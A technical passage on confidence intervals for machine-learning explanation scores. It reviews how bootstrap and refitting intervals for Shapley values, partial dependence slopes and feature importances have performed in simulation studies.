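The description mentions no noise in the outputs. Without noise, linear regression recovers a linear truth exactly from a few rows, so its success with 2,000 is almost no evidence about sampling error. The remaining errors come mostly from a mismatch between the learner and the true model. For example, if the true model is x² and the inputs are standard normal, the best straight line is flat, so linear regression attributes nothing to the input however far it moves. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) points out that some sampling variation remains even without noise, because a line fitted to a curve depends on which inputs were sampled.

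The larger errors for polynomials also partly reflect the scale of the outputs. With standard normal inputs, the standard deviation is 5 for the term 5x and about 49 for 5x⁴, and the mean absolute error does not adjust for scale. Its variation across the 100 true models partly reflects differences in difficulty between problems, whereas a standard error describes variation across repeated samples from a single problem.

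The study did not compute confidence intervals in this test, so it provides no evidence on their coverage. The inputs also had the same distribution in both periods, which avoids the two errors in the pay-scale examples.

### Two paradoxes

Two paradoxes from the first section would remain even with perfect knowledge of the mechanisms. In one, a coefficient and its input both change from +1 to −1, and both get a score of zero.

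In this case, the mechanism's score is the change in the coefficient times the average input. The average input is zero, so every refit gives a score of exactly zero and the mechanism's interval has no width, even though the coefficient reversed its sign. If each coefficient has a standard error of 0.1, the input's interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.28. A reader could easily conclude that the data rule out a change in the mechanism. Reporting both orders of replacement prevents this mistake, because the mechanism contributes −2 in one order and +2 in the other.

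The other is the example with three dates. The mechanism's scores for the two steps add up to 1, but comparing the first date directly with the last gives it a score of 0. If the coefficients have independent standard errors of 0.1, the mechanism's interval is 0.72 to 1.28 for the sum of the steps and 0 to 0 for the direct comparison.

Both intervals are correct, and more data would only narrow the first one around 1. The analyst has to choose between the definitions based on what the explanation is for. An analyst who wants to know what drove the output along the way should add up the steps, while one who cares only about the two end states should compare them directly.

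## How refitting intervals have performed in experiments

Simulations with known true scores can show how often such errors make an interval miss the true score. Researchers have tested resampled intervals in three ways. Some count how often the intervals contain the true score. Others check whether less accurate scores have wider intervals, or whether width predicts how much the scores change after retraining. A method can do well on one test and badly on another.

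### Interval width and rank error

In *CXPlain* (2019), Schwab and Karlen trained one neural network to explain another, an image classifier. They defined the importance of a group of pixels as the rise in the classifier's error when those pixels are masked, divided by the sum of the rises for all groups. Computing this directly requires the correct label and a separate run of the classifier for every group. The explanation network learns to predict the importances from the image alone.

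In one experiment, researchers computed intervals by drawing bootstrap samples of the training images, training a new explanation network on each and taking quantiles of the scores. The classifier stayed fixed, so the intervals describe the error in the explanation network's learned approximation, not uncertainty about the classifier. Anyone with labelled images could calculate the classifier's true importances.

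Their test used 100 images of handwritten digits and a classifier that tells 8s from 3s. They ranked the pixels by how much masking each one changed the classifier's log-odds, and compared this ranking with the explanation network's. Among the top 2.5% of pixels, those with wider 90% intervals tended to be further from their correct rank. With five explanation networks, this correlation was significantly better than for random widths, and it was higher with 100.

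This correlation between interval width and error doesn't measure coverage, though Schwab and Karlen treat it as a sign of good calibration. *CXPlain* does not test coverage. Shrinking a set of correct 95% intervals to a tenth of their width would leave the correlation unchanged, but coverage would fall to about 16% if the errors are normally distributed. Intervals can also have correct coverage and be useless for ranking the scores, because they all have the same width when every score has the same standard error.

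### Known slopes in a single data set

Cook, Gupton and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Dependence Functions and Shapley Values*, refitted the predictive model itself. A partial dependence function gives the average prediction when one input is set to a chosen value for every observation and the other inputs keep their observed values. In a linear regression, the slope of this function is the input's coefficient, so the same bootstrap can produce standard errors for both a regression and a machine-learning model.

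The simulated data have 3,000 rows, in which the output is x₁ − 2x₂ + 10x₃ plus noise, and x₄ is irrelevant. The table gives the estimated slopes, with bootstrap standard errors in brackets.

| Input | True slope | Linear regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1.015 (0.012) | 0.62 (0.28) |
| x₂ | −2 | −2.011 (0.012) | −1.55 (0.51) |
| x₃ | 10 | 10.019 (0.012) | 8.68 (1.45) |
| x₄ | 0 | 0.001 (0.012) | −0.01 (0.10) |

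Refitting the linear regression almost exactly reproduced the standard error of 0.013 given by the usual formula. The boosted trees underestimated the size of all three real slopes by 13% to 38%. Cook and colleagues attribute this to flatter stretches at the edges of each input's range.

Every true slope is within 1.4 standard errors of the boosted estimate. Because the slope of a boosted model varies along the curve, the table's standard errors are averages of the standard errors at separate points. The standard error of the average slope cannot be larger than this average, and it is usually smaller because errors at different points partly cancel. A correct interval for the average slope of x₃ might therefore exclude 10.

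They bootstrapped Shapley values in the same way, refitting the model in each round and averaging an input's contribution over the rows. For the linear regression, the curves for x₁ and x₄ had slopes of about 1 and 0, matching the true coefficients. The curves for the boosted trees were similar but more jagged.

Measuring coverage requires more than one data set. *Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained* (2020) measures it by drawing many samples from a population whose Shapley values are known, computing a bootstrap percentile interval from each sample, and counting how many intervals contain the true value.

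### Coverage and width without access to the model

Ahn, Grana and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access*, estimate how sensitive a model's prediction is to each input when an analyst has a list of the model's inputs and predictions but cannot run the model. They fit a polynomial to the listed points closest to the case in question and compute its slope at that case. For the interval, they refit the polynomial on random subsets of those points and take percentiles of the slopes, leaving the original model unchanged.

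One simulation replaced the model with a known function of two continuous and two categorical inputs, so the true slopes could be found by differentiation. It varied the number of nearby points, the subset size and the polynomial degree, and recorded the coverage and average width of the intervals for one continuous input.

The bootstrap and the standard regression formula gave equally wide intervals for the same coverage, up to about 80%. Beyond that, widening the intervals kept raising coverage for the bootstrap but added little for the formula. BayesLIME, a Bayesian method that normally queries the model but here had only the fixed list, also stayed below about 80% coverage unless its intervals were impractically wide.

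Ahn and colleagues avoid the term "confidence interval" because a local polynomial only approximates the model, and they do not compare coverage with a nominal level such as 95%. Their results favour the bootstrap at high coverage but do not show how to reach 95%. In a real application the true slopes are unknown, so a user can choose the interval's width but cannot measure its coverage.

The simulation also shows how a narrow interval can mislead. Using more nearby points narrowed the intervals, which Ahn and colleagues attribute partly to the stiffness of the polynomial. Similarly, a straight line fitted to longer and longer stretches of a sine wave approaches the horizontal. Refitting then gives consistent slopes near zero, even where the wave is steep.

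Larger subsets also narrowed the intervals, as the formula for subset size predicts. In two of the three applications to real data, each subset contained 90% of the nearby points. If those points were drawn without replacement, subsets of that size would make the intervals for a smooth score about a third of the correct width.

### Low coverage with a good ranking

*FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed coverage figures. FADO is a neural network that takes a table of data and estimates the causal effect of each feature on the outcome. The effect is the average change in the outcome caused by moving the feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. The researchers trained the network on synthetic tables from known causal models, for which they could compute the true effects.

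The intervals came from resampling the rows of a table 100 times and running the same network on each version. The network reads a table instead of fitting a model to it, so the intervals capture the sampling error in the table but not the uncertainty from training the network. The results were then compared with the true effects in causal models that the network had not seen.

| Type of causal model | Coverage of 95% intervals | Rank correlation between spread and error |
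|---|---|---|
| Linear, effects identifiable | 82% | 0.88 |
| Linear, effects not identifiable | 39% | 0.89 |
| Hidden common causes | 72% | 0.89 |
| Neural networks | 56% | 0.66 |
| Mixture of types | 65% | 0.78 |

Coverage was worst for the linear models whose effects are not identifiable, even though their ranking was almost the best. These models have normally distributed noise, so the data cannot determine the direction of the arrows, and the network in effect averages over the possible directions. Resampling the rows does not reveal this ambiguity. Coverage was 25% for features that affect the outcome and 45% for those that don't.

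Two sets of coverage figures in *FADO* contain errors. For neural networks, *FADO* reports 70% coverage for real causes and 67% for the other features, so coverage for all features should lie between the two, but the reported figure is 56%. For the mixture, it reports 71% and 73% for the two groups but 65% overall. Whichever numbers are right, coverage is far below 95%.

Widening every interval by the same factor would not solve the problem. If the errors are roughly normal, the intervals would have to be about 1.5 times as wide in the identifiable linear models and almost four times as wide in the others. An analyst with real data usually does not know which case applies.

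The ranking is still useful. As the researchers dropped the features with the largest spread, the average error of the remaining estimates fell steadily, while dropping features at random made no difference. This held for real data with simulated outcomes and for a laboratory light tunnel whose effects other researchers had measured by experiment. The bootstrap also ranked errors slightly better than the disagreement between five networks, which had correlations with error of 0.52 to 0.89. The uncertainty estimates built into CausalPFN, a similar network for a single treatment, were almost unrelated to its errors.

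Part of the high correlation between spread and error probably comes from easy cases. Many features have no effect, and when the network correctly identifies one, both the spread and the error are close to zero. The difference between these features and the rest is enough to produce a strong correlation, even if the spread predicts the error poorly among features that do have an effect.

An individual interval can also be badly wrong. In a marketing experiment, a retailer e-mailed randomly chosen customers and recorded who visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added a column containing this outcome plus noise. Changing the column could not cause anyone to visit the site, so its true effect is zero. FADO estimated an effect of 1.03 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 1.32.

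### Coverage of importance measures

Other coverage studies concern the overall importance of an input, and they show how much depends on the choice of standard error. A common procedure splits the data at random into training and test parts, refits the model, measures importance on the test part, and averages the results over k splits. If s is the standard deviation across splits, the naive standard error of the average is s/√k. This is far too small, because the splits reuse the same data. A correction that Nadeau and Bengio published in 2003 replaces it with

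s · √(1/k + n₂/n₁)

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the training and test parts. With 100 splits and a third of the data in the test part, the standard error rises from 0.10s to 0.71s.

*xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package for feature importance, compares three intervals for permutation importance. The uncorrected intervals were very narrow, the corrected ones were much wider, and the plain percentile ones were in between. The paper describes the coverage of the corrected intervals as "improved (though still imperfect)" and calls their use with other importance measures experimental. Golchian and Wright also use this kind of correction for SHAP importance, and acknowledge that data often violate its assumptions.

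The correction would be wrong for unit-level attributions, because it suits scores that average over the test rows, and an attribution for one person depends only on the data that trained the mechanisms. For a smooth score of this kind, the formula for subset size gives a standard error of s · √(n₁/n₂), or 1.41s in the example. Using 0.71s instead would halve the interval's width and reduce its coverage to about two thirds.

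Intervals based on influence functions have done better in simulations, although they are for a different quantity. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports coverage for 50 simulated data sets of 500 rows, under four settings of the estimator. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true importance about 97% of the time for the three relevant features and 91% for the two irrelevant ones. With 50 data sets, each individual coverage figure has a Monte Carlo standard error of about 3 percentage points. Lower coverage for the irrelevant features would fit the general difficulty with intervals for scores at zero.

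Bootstrap intervals can match intervals based on influence functions when the estimator is suitable. In *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020), the two had about the same coverage and width, though the bootstrap intervals were slightly narrower in the smaller samples.

### Predicting the effect of retraining

If retraining takes a lot of compute, an analyst may want to know which scores it would change without doing it. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this in decision trees and random forests, and tests it against 100 bootstrap retrainings.

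A classification tree sorts cases into groups called leaves and uses the share of positive cases in each leaf as its prediction. The method calculates how far a SHAP score could move if a few cases with unknown outcomes joined the training data while the tree's splits stayed the same. For example, a leaf with 20 positive cases out of 60 predicts 0.333. One more case would change this to 20/61 (0.328) if it were negative or 21/61 (0.344) if it were positive. Because a SHAP score is a weighted sum of the leaves' predictions, the method needs only a short calculation to find the lowest and highest scores that the extra cases could produce.

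Zhu and colleagues apply this to a patient whom a tree predicts to be free of diabetes. When two extra cases are allowed, the size of the score ranges from 0.133 to 0.141 for blood glucose, from 0.122 to 0.135 for body mass index and from 0.053 to 0.073 for age. The first two ranges overlap, so it is uncertain which of those inputs matters more, but both clearly matter more than age. These ranges have no nominal coverage because their width depends on how many extra cases the user allows.

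In the main test, the researchers retrained each model on 100 bootstrap samples and recorded the gap between each feature's highest and lowest score. They then checked whether features with wider calculated ranges also had wider gaps. Across four data sets of 351 to 14,264 cases, the average rank correlation between the two was 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees and 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests. Allowing one or three extra cases instead of two changed the correlations by at most 0.01.

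The difference between trees and forests is plausible because retraining a single tree often changes its splits, which the method holds fixed, while a forest averages over 100 trees and depends less on any particular split. For forests, the calculation takes little compute and finds the scores that retraining would change most.

It does not predict the size of those changes, because a rank correlation ignores scale. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is not a confidence interval, because it keeps growing with more retrainings. For normally distributed scores, the gap averages about 5 standard deviations with 100 retrainings, while a 95% interval spans 3.9. The comparison also doesn't use true scores, so a learner that makes the same mistake after every retraining would have narrow gaps, and a method that predicted those gaps correctly would still get a perfect rank correlation.

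Comparisons of repeated runs with a fixed model also can't show whether the scores are correct. Madaan and colleagues ran four explanation methods many times on the same cases and compared the widths of the resulting intervals. A method that always returned the same wrong scores would have an interval width of zero. They also found that a feature's score was almost unrelated to its variability, with average correlations of 0.13 and 0.01 in their two data sets. Users therefore can't assume that the top features have the most stable scores.

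Repeating the computation gives a direct measure of the correct spread for Monte Carlo error. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) did this for a linear model of life expectancy with five inputs, without refitting the model. It compared bootstrap estimates of the standard deviation with the actual variation over 300 fresh samples of input combinations. The bootstrap in the R package shapr sometimes slightly overestimated the standard deviation, and a new version sometimes slightly underestimated it.

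### The mechanism's own share

These experiments all score the inputs, and none tests an interval for the mechanism's own share of a change. Budhathoki and colleagues compared estimated mechanism shares with true ones in a reliability simulation, but they included no intervals.

The closest application is in Cook, Modig and Palmer (2024), *Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Marginal Effects and Shapley Values*, a revision of the 2021 paper. It examines how buyers' preferences changed during the COVID housing boom in Boise, Idaho, which is a change in the mechanism that turns a house's features into its price. But nobody knows the true change, so we cannot use real sales to check whether an interval covers it.

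The results for inputs do not apply to the mechanism, because the mechanism's share depends on the difference between two fitted functions. If boosted trees underestimate a slope by 13% in both periods, the input's share is 13% too small, but the errors cancel in the mechanism's share. The errors do not cancel if one survey is larger and its fit is less biased, as in the ridge regression example. Coverage for the mechanism could therefore be better or worse than for the inputs.

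A simple direct test would simulate 1,000 pairs of surveys from two known mechanisms, compute an interval for the mechanism's share from each pair, and count how many intervals contain the true value. The measured coverage would have a Monte Carlo standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. With 1,000 refits per pair, the test would require two million model fits, which would be fast for linear regression but slow for most other learners. Using Lam's method with 20 refits would reduce this to about 42,000 fits, but would test Lam's interval rather than the percentile interval.

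The test should include pairs of identical mechanisms, because analysts often want to know whether the mechanism changed at all. It should also include surveys of different sizes and inputs whose distribution shifts between the periods, because both can create a false mechanism share that recurs in every refit.
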